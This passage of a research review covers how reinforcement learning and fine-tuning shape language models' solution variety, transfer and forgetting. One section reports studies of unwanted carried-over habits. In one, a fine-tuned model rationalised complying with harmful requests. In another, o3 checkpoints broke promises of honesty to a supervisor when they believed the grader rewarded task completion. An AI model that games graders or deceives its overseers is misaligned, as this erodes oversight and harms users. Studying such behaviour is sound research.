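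Every round included solutions from a stronger model, which Yue and colleagues had already found helpful to imitate, so the result can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The scores before training are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on single attempts, yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge mathematical reasoning. The test settings may have lowered its score, perhaps by cutting off long answers. If so, some of the gain could come from learning to answer within those settings.

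All the models in this dispute are open-weight and have at most 32 billion parameters. Frontier developers use far more reinforcement learning on more varied tasks, so their models may have gained more new solutions, lost more old ones, or both.

### Listing every solution to a problem

Pass@k can't show that a model has dropped an approach to a problem it still solves. Qiancheng Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured that loss directly with Countdown, a puzzle in which a player must combine three or four numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7.

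A program can list every solution to such a puzzle, counting trivial reorderings as one solution. Zhou and Li define solution coverage as the share of those solutions that a model produces in 320 attempts, averaged over puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO, and tested saved versions of the model on 150 new puzzles. They also used 135 puzzles to test a public series of models that someone else had trained with GRPO.

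| Version | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 7.6% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5% while coverage fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. (Zhou and Li write that pass@1 rose more than fiftyfold between these steps, but the figures in their table give a rise of about 5.6 times.)

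Reinforcement learning increased the range of solutions at first and reduced it later. Coverage in the PPO run peaked at step 50 and then fell, but the final model still beat the base model at every number of attempts in the table. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base model overtook the trained one. Before training, fewer than 3% of the model's answers were in a valid format, and the first 50 steps presumably taught it to write answers that the checker could read.

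Stopping early would not have been a good remedy in Countdown, because most of the gain in pass@1 came during the same steps as the loss of coverage. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with 20 passes, by contrast, the extra training lowered pass@256 and hardly raised pass@1.

Between step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6% even on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps. Another 33 puzzles went from solved to unsolved, and the model still solved none of them when given 2,048 attempts at each. In the standard 320 attempts, though, the final model never wrote a readable answer to any of those 33, so part of that loss may be a formatting problem.

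### Where the solutions disappear

The model could have stopped producing a solution either because it no longer starts that way or because it can no longer finish. To tell which, Zhou and Li measured the probability the model assigned to 1,530 correct solutions at training steps 25 and 275. Each token up to the first arithmetic operation became about 90 times less probable on average, while each later token became only about 1.3 times less probable. The GRPO series showed the same imbalance.

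The researchers then supplied the beginning of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and had the model finish it. The final PPO model produced a valid solution with the chosen opening in 1.8% of attempts without this help and 21.2% with it. Choosing the remaining steps at random would have worked about 7% of the time, so the model was doing more than guessing. At step 50, the success rate with the same help was only 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing solutions even though it started fewer kinds of solution on its own.

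Openings that the model had recently stopped using were the easiest to bring back. The model used 28 openings at step 50 that it never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied those openings, the final model completed 52.9% of its attempts.

But "open inside" overstates how well the model does on the rest. On a larger set of 276 openings that the final model never used, it completed only 8.7% of attempts. On puzzles with four numbers, where more work remains after the first step, it completed 4.9%, compared with 1.3% for random choices. The main result therefore depends heavily on short puzzles. Zhou and Li also found that in longer mathematics problems the first step is still the main bottleneck, but later mistakes matter more than in short puzzles.

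### Restoring or keeping variety

Since the missing solutions mostly disappear at the first step, a remedy should change how the model starts. Zhou and Li compared several remedies on 100 of the puzzles, with 64 attempts at each:

| Method | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Final model, unchanged | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| More randomness in the output | 26.4% | 12.7% |
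| Blend some layers with the step-50 model | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. To blend two versions, Zhou and Li took a weighted average of their parameters in layers 20 to 28 and left the other layers as they were in the final model. This raised coverage by 37% in relative terms without lowering pass@1, which rose slightly, possibly by chance. The blended model still missed about 85% of the valid solutions.

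Asking the model for another method barely increased the variety of its solutions, so a user whose model keeps offering the same fix may not get a different one by asking. Taking half the attempts from the early model restored the most variety, but the early model was so inaccurate that this nearly halved the single-attempt score.

Other training methods reduce the range of solutions less. Lochab and colleagues changed GRPO to give rarer correct solutions a larger share of the reinforcement. In three models, average pass@64 over five mathematics benchmarks was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Pass@1 was 2 points lower in the smallest model and almost the same in the other two.

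Supervised fine-tuning can also preserve variety. Zhou and Li trained a model to imitate several solutions to each Countdown puzzle. It covered 70.9% of the solutions to new puzzles with a pass@1 of 33.3%, while the final GRPO model covered 26.8% with a pass@1 of 42.9%. Coverage was 47.1% when the training examples showed one solution per puzzle and 76.6% when they showed up to eight. This fits the title of *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (ICLR 2026), which Lochab and colleagues cite among earlier reports of narrowing. Zhou and Li cite *MATH-Beyond*, an ICLR 2026 benchmark that tests whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its base.

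Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce variety much. On six mathematics benchmarks, Zhou and Li recorded the first calculation in each attempt. The last column below expresses their measure of variety as the number of equally common first calculations that would give the same variety.

| Model with 7 billion parameters | pass@1 | pass@64 | First calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 37.9% | 75.4% | 2.9 |
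| Qwen, after direct RLVR | 51.0% | 76.0% | 2.1 |
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 52.6% | 79.5% | 3.5 |
| OLMo-3, after fine-tuning | 44.7% | 78.1% | 3.3 |
| OLMo-3, after preference training and RLVR | 61.3% | 82.8% | 3.1 |

Direct RLVR reduced the variety of Qwen's solutions by more than a quarter, while the variety of OLMo-3's hardly changed, even though its accuracy rose more. Before RLVR, OLMo-3's developers had trained it on example solutions and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Those stages may have preserved its variety, but the two models also started from different base models and used different training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

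### Whether fewer approaches cause failures on variants

One of Zhou and Li's examples is a word problem about a man baking cookies. The Qwen base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After direct RLVR, the model mostly used algebra and never worked backwards in 64 attempts. It could still solve the problem, and presumably could also solve a version with new names or numbers, since algebra would work there too. Losing an approach therefore does not explain well why models fail on the mildest variants.

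Concentrating on one approach can even make a model more consistent. In the worked example with algebra and working backwards, the chance of four right answers in a row rises from 6% to 86% over five updates.

Narrowing the range of solutions could hurt a model when a change to a problem rules out the approach the model uses most, as in the hard alterations of competition problems. Lochab and colleagues prove that if a change disables some of the correct solutions, and nobody knows which, the model with the best worst-case score is the one that uses all the correct solutions equally often.

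Narrowing can reduce a model's success on one variant without lowering its average across variants. After five updates, the model in the example uses algebra 90% of the time and works backwards 6% of the time. It therefore solves a variant that rules out algebra only 6% of the time, but one that rules out working backwards 90% of the time. An equally accurate model that used each approach 48% of the time would solve either variant 48% of the time. If both variants are equally likely, the two models have the same average of 48%, which is higher than the untrained model's 25%. The calculation also assumes that a model never switches approach partway through, although models that write out their reasoning can.

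These experiments provide little direct evidence on this question. Lochab and colleagues mainly used ordinary benchmarks in their tests, not variants of the same problems. Zhou and Li came closer when they made the final Countdown model start with a different arithmetic operation. It succeeded in 28.6% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when it chose freely. If narrowing had left the model unable to solve problems without its usual approach, its accuracy should have fallen. But the imposed operation always came from a real solution, so it was also a hint, and the margin of error includes a fall of nearly 6 points.

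RLVR also can't be the original cause of failures on variants, because many of the models that lost accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, such as Llama 3 8B, came out before RLVR became common. RLVR could still add to the problem in newer models.

A better test would be to train two copies of a model to the same pass@1, one with ordinary GRPO and one with a method that preserves variety, then give both copies some variants that rule out the usual approach and others that allow it. If narrowing the range of solutions causes failures, the GRPO copy should do worse than the other copy on variants that rule out its usual approach and about as well on the rest. Countdown would suit this test because a program can ban a particular first step and confirm that a solution still exists.

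## Testing whether trained skills carry over to other tasks

A model that has lost some of its ways of solving arithmetic puzzles may still have become better at programming. Researchers use "transfer" to mean improvement on tasks outside the training set, and they measure it separately from the variety of solutions. Transfer is relevant to Sutskever's claim that models generalize poorly, because if practice in mathematics also improves programming and leaves older skills intact, companies need fewer training environments than he feared.

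### What a fair comparison needs

Most experiments on transfer compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates worked solutions. A fair comparison starts from two copies of one base model, gives both the same problems and trains each copy with a different method. It then measures four things separately:

- new problems of the kind used in training
- the same task under changed rules
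- other subjects
- skills the model had before training

An average over all four could hide a loss of older skills.

Even a careful comparison of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can't use identical training data. Reinforcement learning needs only a problem and its final answer, but SFT needs a full solution, which usually comes from a stronger model. The model trained with SFT therefore gets more information, but it also has to learn another model's way of writing. The two methods may also need different numbers of passes through the data.

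### Changed rules in a card game and a city

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. One is a card game, similar to Countdown, in which the player combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. The other is following written directions through real city streets. The model practised with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right".

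Each task had a text version and a version with pictures. The table gives accuracy under the new rules, which for navigation means the share of individual steps that were right.

| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
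| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised scores and SFT lowered them in all four cases, but most of the gap between the two comes from the drop after SFT. In the text card game, the two copies ended 11.6 points apart, and SFT's decline accounts for 8.1 of those points. In text navigation, it accounts for 79.5 of 90.5 points. A model that keeps answering "north" when it has to choose between left and right would score close to zero even if it knew the correct route, so the SFT copy may have lost its ability to follow a new instruction rather than its ability to navigate.

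The benefit of reinforcement learning itself was clearer when the rules stayed the same and only the pictures changed. Reinforcement learning on black cards raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, and reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered both scores.

The reinforcement learning runs began from a model that had already been through some SFT, although the paper's title makes the two methods sound like alternatives. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT in the card game, every run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling replies that the checker could not score. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under the new rules once a model had been through too much SFT on the old ones.

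The transfer also depended on feedback from a checker, which the model could use to revise its answers. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new card rules by 6.0 points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with more realistic tasks in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems. They trained one with SFT to imitate solutions in which the larger Qwen3-32B had reached the right answer, and the other with GRPO.

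| Benchmark | What it tests | Base | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up information | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

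Both copies improved at science and planning without training on either. They differed most on programming and on tasks that need little reasoning, where the SFT copy scored well below the base model. GRPO raised the programming score by 11 points and barely changed the instruction-following score.

Some of SFT's losses probably come from the format of the answers. HaluEval asks for a yes or no, so guessing should score about 50%, and ignorance alone can't explain a score of 2.3%. The SFT copy had probably stopped answering in a format the scoring program could read. That is still a problem for users, but it is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

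Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 public models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better. They summarised each model with an index:

transfer index = 100 × average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score, so a low starting score can inflate it. One SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, has an index of 742, compared with 80 for the GRPO model. The SFT model's index is so high because its ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 69.3% and because the index divides by its gain in mathematics, which was small. It scored worse than the GRPO model on almost every benchmark, so the individual scores are a better guide than the index.

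Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, repeated the comparison on two smaller Qwen models, using the same set of roughly 47,000 mathematics problems. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 30.1% after SFT and 76.1% after GRPO. As in the earlier comparison, the gap between the SFT and GRPO copies comes mainly from the drop after SFT.

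### Longer imitation can transfer too

In April 2026, Ren, Wang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many of these comparisons had stopped SFT too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the same base model Huan and colleagues had used, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions generated by Qwen3-32B. As in earlier comparisons, one pass through the data made the model much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. They then trained for eight passes and tested the model along the way.

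| Benchmark | Before training | Lowest point | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 11.3% | 66.0% |
| GPQA | 41.8% | 28.3% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 14.8% | 55.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8% | 37.8% | 74.4% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 36.1% | 68.9% |

Every score fell during the first quarter of the first pass and later rose above its starting level. The model's answers lengthened as scores fell and shortened as they recovered. On GPQA, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000 when the score was lowest, then shrank to 9,000. Ren and colleagues think the model first copies the length of its teacher's solutions and only later learns to reason well. Some of the drop in scores may also come from answers that hit the limit of about 33,000 tokens before reaching a conclusion.

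Repetition helped more than new examples, which is surprising if SFT works mainly by memorizing. With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, training for eight passes through 2,500 examples led to a score of 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000 examples. Clear signs of overfitting appeared only when the researchers doubled both the learning rate and the number of passes and did not lower the learning rate during training.

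The content of the examples mattered as well. When the model trained on human-written solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps, its programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to Countdown puzzles raised the AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%, although the puzzles involve only basic arithmetic. Training on solutions to real mathematics problems, with the exploratory reasoning removed, raised it only to 17.0%.

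The Countdown result suggests that the model carried over a procedure of trying something, checking it, and going back to try something else. But the same Countdown training barely helped a weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, whose AIME score rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%. The smallest Qwen model gained little even from the mathematics data.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the training examples as the problem and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap with RL in models that work with pictures and text.

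Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, and the results on general abilities were mixed. But their GRPO model reached only 19.7% on AIME 2024, while Huan and colleagues' reached 55.7% from the same starting point. So each study seems to have compared a model trained well with one method to a model trained poorly with the other.

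The stronger run from each study gives a rough idea of what the methods can do. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, GRPO added 15 points on GPQA, 11 on LiveCodeBench and 1 on IFEval. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, eight passes of SFT added 22, 18 and 5 points on the same benchmarks. The data and test settings differ, so these figures don't show that SFT is better, but they are evidence that skills learned by imitation can transfer. The SFT model may also have picked up habits that its teacher learned through reinforcement learning, in which case both methods contributed to its gains.

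### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training can change a model's behaviour a lot or a little for the same gain in accuracy. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL(q‖p) = sum over all outputs y of q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

Here p is the original model's probability of producing an output and q is the trained model's. The divergence is zero if training doesn't change these probabilities.

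Take the earlier example of a model that solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time, by working backwards 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. Three trained models could all reach 100% accuracy and still differ in how far they have moved:

| Trained model | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| Algebra 80%, working backwards 20% | 0.69 |
| Always algebra | 0.92 |
| Always working backwards | 2.30 |

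A model in reinforcement learning trains on its own attempts, most of which use algebra, so it is likely to end near one of the top two rows. An SFT model learns the method its examples use, so it ends up in the bottom row if the teacher always works backwards.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning finds the accurate model closest to the original. In this example, that model keeps the four-to-one mix. Lochab and colleagues showed that, in practice, GRPO tends to drift towards the more common solution. But even a model that always uses algebra is much closer to the original than one that always works backwards, so reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of solutions and still stay close to the original model.

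To test whether distance predicts forgetting, the team trained dozens of versions of a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested them on unrelated skills. The versions trained with supervised fine-tuning lost old skills as they improved at the new task, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of theirs.

The researchers measured the relationship more exactly in a toy experiment. They trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind, so "2" was an acceptable answer for a picture of an 8. They then checked how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. KL divergence on the digit task, calculated with p and q swapped, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The swapped version predicted forgetting slightly better than the formula above. In the language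 models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

They also worked out which correct answers would change the network least, and trained an SFT copy on those. That copy forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Another SFT copy, which imitated a model trained with reinforcement learning, kept its old skills about as well as that model did. Forgetting therefore comes from training on examples far from what the model would already produce, and SFT can avoid it by using closer ones.

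Learning from mistakes mattered less for preserving old skills. A simplified form of reinforcement learning that reinforced only right answers preserved them about as well as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

These results are about keeping old skills, so they don't explain how practice in mathematics improves programming. They also come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds for frontier models.

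### How much of the model has to change

A language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, looked at how reinforcement learning changes each one. (This is Yuchen Cai's group, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, and not the team behind the curriculum experiments.) If W is a matrix before training, the change ΔW can be written as a sum of simple patterns:

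ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each pattern combines one column of numbers, u, with one row, v, and has strength σ. The researchers kept only the strongest pattern in each matrix, scaled it up to match the size of the full change, and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting model had 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. Models trained by SFT or distillation needed many more patterns.

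According to the abstract, this recovers over 99% of the performance gains, but a ratio of accuracies doesn't support a claim that strong. If training raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, a rebuilt model at 79.2% would have 99% of the trained model's accuracy but 96% of the gain. "One direction" also means one in each matrix, and a model has hundreds of matrices. Even so, the useful part of the change is very simple. It also grows so steadily that the researchers could predict the end of a run from its early part, which sped up training by up to 2.5 times.

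Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes the weight matrices in every possible direction. This finding and the earlier one can both be true, since most of those changes may be too small or irrelevant to affect accuracy.

Shi and colleagues studied the models' internal activity instead of their weights. They used a sparse crosscoder, which breaks the activity of two or more models into a shared list of features, each active on only some inputs. SFT created many features that the base model barely used, and it dropped some that the base model had relied on. GRPO created few features and mostly adjusted the strength of existing ones.

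They then looked for features responsible for the transfer. For each of five tests outside mathematics, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the GRPO model got right, and picked out the features that were much more active in the GRPO model. In the smaller Qwen model, fifty features were picked out on all five tests. Switching them off made the GRPO model fail 14% to 46% of the collected questions, and strengthening them in the base model let it answer 21% to 38% correctly.

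The choice of questions makes these effects look stronger than they are. The base model started at 0% on the collected questions and the GRPO model at 100%, so almost any disturbance would move the scores in the expected direction. On a question with four options, a base model that switched from its wrong answer to another option at random would be right a third of the time. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to these fifty features. The finding is more credible because two tests that played no part in choosing the features gave similar results, but those tests used questions selected in the same way.

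None of this shows that reinforcement learning makes a model narrow. A small, simple change could strengthen a habit that is useful everywhere, such as checking an answer, or one that helps only with competition problems. Cai and colleagues mainly tested on reasoning benchmarks, which can't show which kind of habit the training strengthened. The transfer from mathematics to programming is better evidence, and it suggests that the habit is generally useful. It also adds to Lambert's evidence against Sutskever's single-mindedness explanation, at least for models of this size trained on one subject.

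### Unwanted habits that carry over

Training on one task can also cause unwanted behaviour on others. In tests by Ren and colleagues, a base model complied with 20.0% of harmful requests, and with 53.7% after SFT on mathematics problems with long reasoning. SFT on the same problems without the exploratory reasoning raised the figure only to 23.3%. The model trained on long reasoning often began with a warning, reasoned that the answer was "for educational purposes" and then gave it. Ren and colleagues suspect that it had learned to look for ways around obstacles and treated its tendency to refuse as one of them.

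Reinforcement learning may teach a different general strategy called reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward. A grader is whatever scores the model's attempts, such as a set of tests or another model. Reward hacking, by contrast, means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of reward-seeking without reward hacking, in which a model could cheat on a programming task but decides against it because a grader would probably detect the cheating.

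Reward-seeking is hard to detect because satisfying the grader and doing the task properly usually lead to the same action. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed.

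Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader shifted the early version's behaviour by 16 points and the late version's by 78. A model that followed only its developers' wishes should have shifted in the opposite direction, because in the first column the leadership wanted honesty.

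Later versions might simply be more easily influenced by documents of any kind. Højmark and colleagues checked this on 14 programming tests with harmless preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the grader's preference in the documents conflicted with that of users or developers, later versions sided with the grader more often. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the results changed much less over the run. The size of the trend varied from test to test.

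These were unreleased versions from a single run, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. It was a small project for a training course, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

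Reward-seeking could widen the gap between benchmarks and ordinary use. A model trying to maximize its score does well on a benchmark, which has a grader. But users often want things that no test checks, such as code that the next programmer can extend, and a reward-seeking model would be less likely to provide them. So far this is a hypothesis, because measuring how much a model seeks reward doesn't show how much that contributes to its failures on variants.

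### More varied training may favour reward-seeking

Patel suggested to Sutskever that companies could work around weak generalization by training models in a wider range of environments. In theory, this should also favor strategies that work in every environment over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a developer reinforces 1,000 successful attempts. With one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. With 100 environments, each such trick is reinforced about ten times, while a strategy that works in all of them can still be reinforced all 1,000 times.

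*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, applies this reasoning to reward-seeking. In the model, each attempt either involves thinking about the reward or relies on a skill specific to the environment. Practice improves both, and improvement in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. Even if thinking about the reward is very rare at first, it eventually takes over if there are enough environments. More environments are needed if it starts out rarer.

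The result depends on the assumptions that thinking about the reward earns more on average than the local skill and transfers at least as well. The model also assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help an attempt that involves thinking about the reward, which is probably unrealistic, according to the essay. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with reward. By the same logic, varied training should also favour the general skills developers want.

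*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more formal way to measure which traits reinforcement learning makes more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. If that is right, adding environments could improve a model's scores on unfamiliar tasks while still leaving it motivated by reward. Such a model would be least reliable where it saw no sign of a grader, and benchmark scores would not reveal this weakness.

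### Training on reasons instead of test cases

To improve the conduct of older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained them on cases like those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). The models did better on that test but not on separate audits of their behaviour.

Less direct training carried over better to other tasks. When a model learned to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. The person faced the choice in training but the model faced it in the test, so familiarity with the format can't easily explain the improvement. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

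Similarly, in the Countdown experiment, examples of searching and checking improved performance on competition mathematics more than finished solutions to mathematics problems did. In both cases the more useful examples included the reasoning behind an answer. But a model may already have learned what good conduct is and need only a little training to act on it. Teaching it a skill it lacks could be harder, and explanations might help less.

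## Separating the effect of scale from the effect of training design

The scale hypothesis is that models fail on variants because they are too small or trained too briefly. If so, the gap between their scores on benchmarks and on variants should shrink as developers add parameters and compute, even if the training tasks stay the same. The design hypothesis attributes the failures to what the training rewards and which tasks it includes, so the gap should depend on those choices even between models with the same size and compute. Kutasov and colleagues changed how Claude models behaved on unfamiliar tasks by changing the training examples, without making the models larger, but a larger model might also have done better with the old examples.

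### An experiment that would tell them apart

A developer could train a small and a large model from the same family, each in 4 RL environments and again in 256, with the same amount of compute for each pair. These invented figures show the gap, in percentage points, that each hypothesis predicts:

| Model and training | If only scale matters | If only design matters |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 4 environments | 20 | 20 |
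| Small, 256 environments | 20 | 8 |
| Large, 4 environments | 8 | 20 |
| Large, 256 environments | 8 | 8 |

The two middle rows separate the hypotheses, because both predict that the gap falls from 20 to 8 between the top and bottom rows. Comparing successive commercial models is roughly like comparing only the top and bottom rows, since companies change the size, the data, the environments and the amount of reinforcement learning together, and publish few details. The rise from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 on BOBA-Bench could come from any of these changes, and so could the higher scores of the more capable models on Humanity's First Exam.

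A full version would also vary the training objective, for example by comparing ordinary GRPO with a method that preserves several solutions. It would test every model on both variants of familiar tasks and unfamiliar kinds of tasks, because a change could help with one but not the other.

When a model scores high, the gap between its benchmark and variant scores can be small even if variants make it much more likely to fail. Suppose a small model fails 20% of benchmark questions and 40% of variants, and a large one fails 2% and 4%. The gap is 20 points for the small model and 2 for the large one, but both fail twice as often on variants. Researchers should report failure rates as well as the difference between scores.

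Holding compute fixed also complicates the comparison, because a larger model uses more compute per attempt and so trains on fewer attempts. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for reinforcement learning follows a power law in compute, meaning it is proportional to compute raised to some fixed power. If that power were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the best model size ten times as large. A comparison at one level of compute could therefore favour whichever model is closer to the best size for that level.

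*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) divides "more training" into more recorded attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new environments with different rules. Only the last two add variety.

A search found no study of large language models that tests every combination of scale and training design, though existing studies each cover some of them. *SCALER* (2026), which trained models in 2,739 environments, lists the joint effect of environments, model size and compute among the questions for future research.

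### Adding environments without changing the model

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand. Each environment is a program that generates problems, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral, and checks the answers. The researchers trained four models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters in 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments under identical settings. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training.

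All four models did better on the unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. The amount of data can't explain this, because a single environment can generate an unlimited number of problems. The models differed in earlier training as well as size, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The test environments came from the same hand-built collection as the training ones, which may have made transfer easier.

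Zeng and colleagues also gave further training to a model that had been through more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and had stopped improving. About 1,100 more hours in the 400 environments raised its average score on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more hours on its old problems instead raised it by only 0.49.

More compute on the same problems helped little, but almost any new material might have helped a model that had already learned what it could from the old ones. For a fairer comparison, the researchers started with a model that had no previous reinforcement learning for reasoning. They trained one copy in the 400 environments and another on about 103,000 mathematics problems. After the same number of training steps, the copy trained in the environments scored about 2 points higher.

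Variety may not account for all of that lead, because the environments also got harder as the model improved. Whenever the model solved 90% of the problems at an environment's hardest level, the program added a harder level. Models trained in 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty did worse than models trained in the same 256 with adaptive difficulty.

### When more variety stops helping

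*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found less benefit from variety. A terminal agent works by typing commands into a computer. The researchers sorted about 3,500 environments into eight domains, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on some or all of them, and tested it on about 300 held-out tasks from all eight.

| Reinforcement learning | All held-out tasks | Data tasks | Numerical tasks |
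|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 29.2% | 45.5% |
| 2 domains | 49.2% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| 4 domains | 53.6% | 53.8% | 69.7% |
| 6 domains | 55.2% | 50.8% | 63.6% |
| 8 domains | 53.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% |

Training on just two domains, debugging and systems, produced almost four-fifths of the gain from training on all eight. The model also improved on data and numerical tasks, which neither domain covers. Going from four domains to eight made no clear difference. The two-domain run used only about 800 environments, so its lower score may reflect fewer tasks as well as less variety.

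These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Zeng and colleagues. An environment in their study contains a single kind of puzzle, while a domain here contains hundreds of different tasks. Adding variety may help a lot when training is very narrow and much less once it covers a reasonable range.

Two other studies of agents found gains from more varied training. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments. At every model size, scores on a separate tool-use test rose with the number of environments. The step from 50 to 75 environments helped more than the step from 75 to 85, which the paper describes as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the gain per environment may not have diminished.

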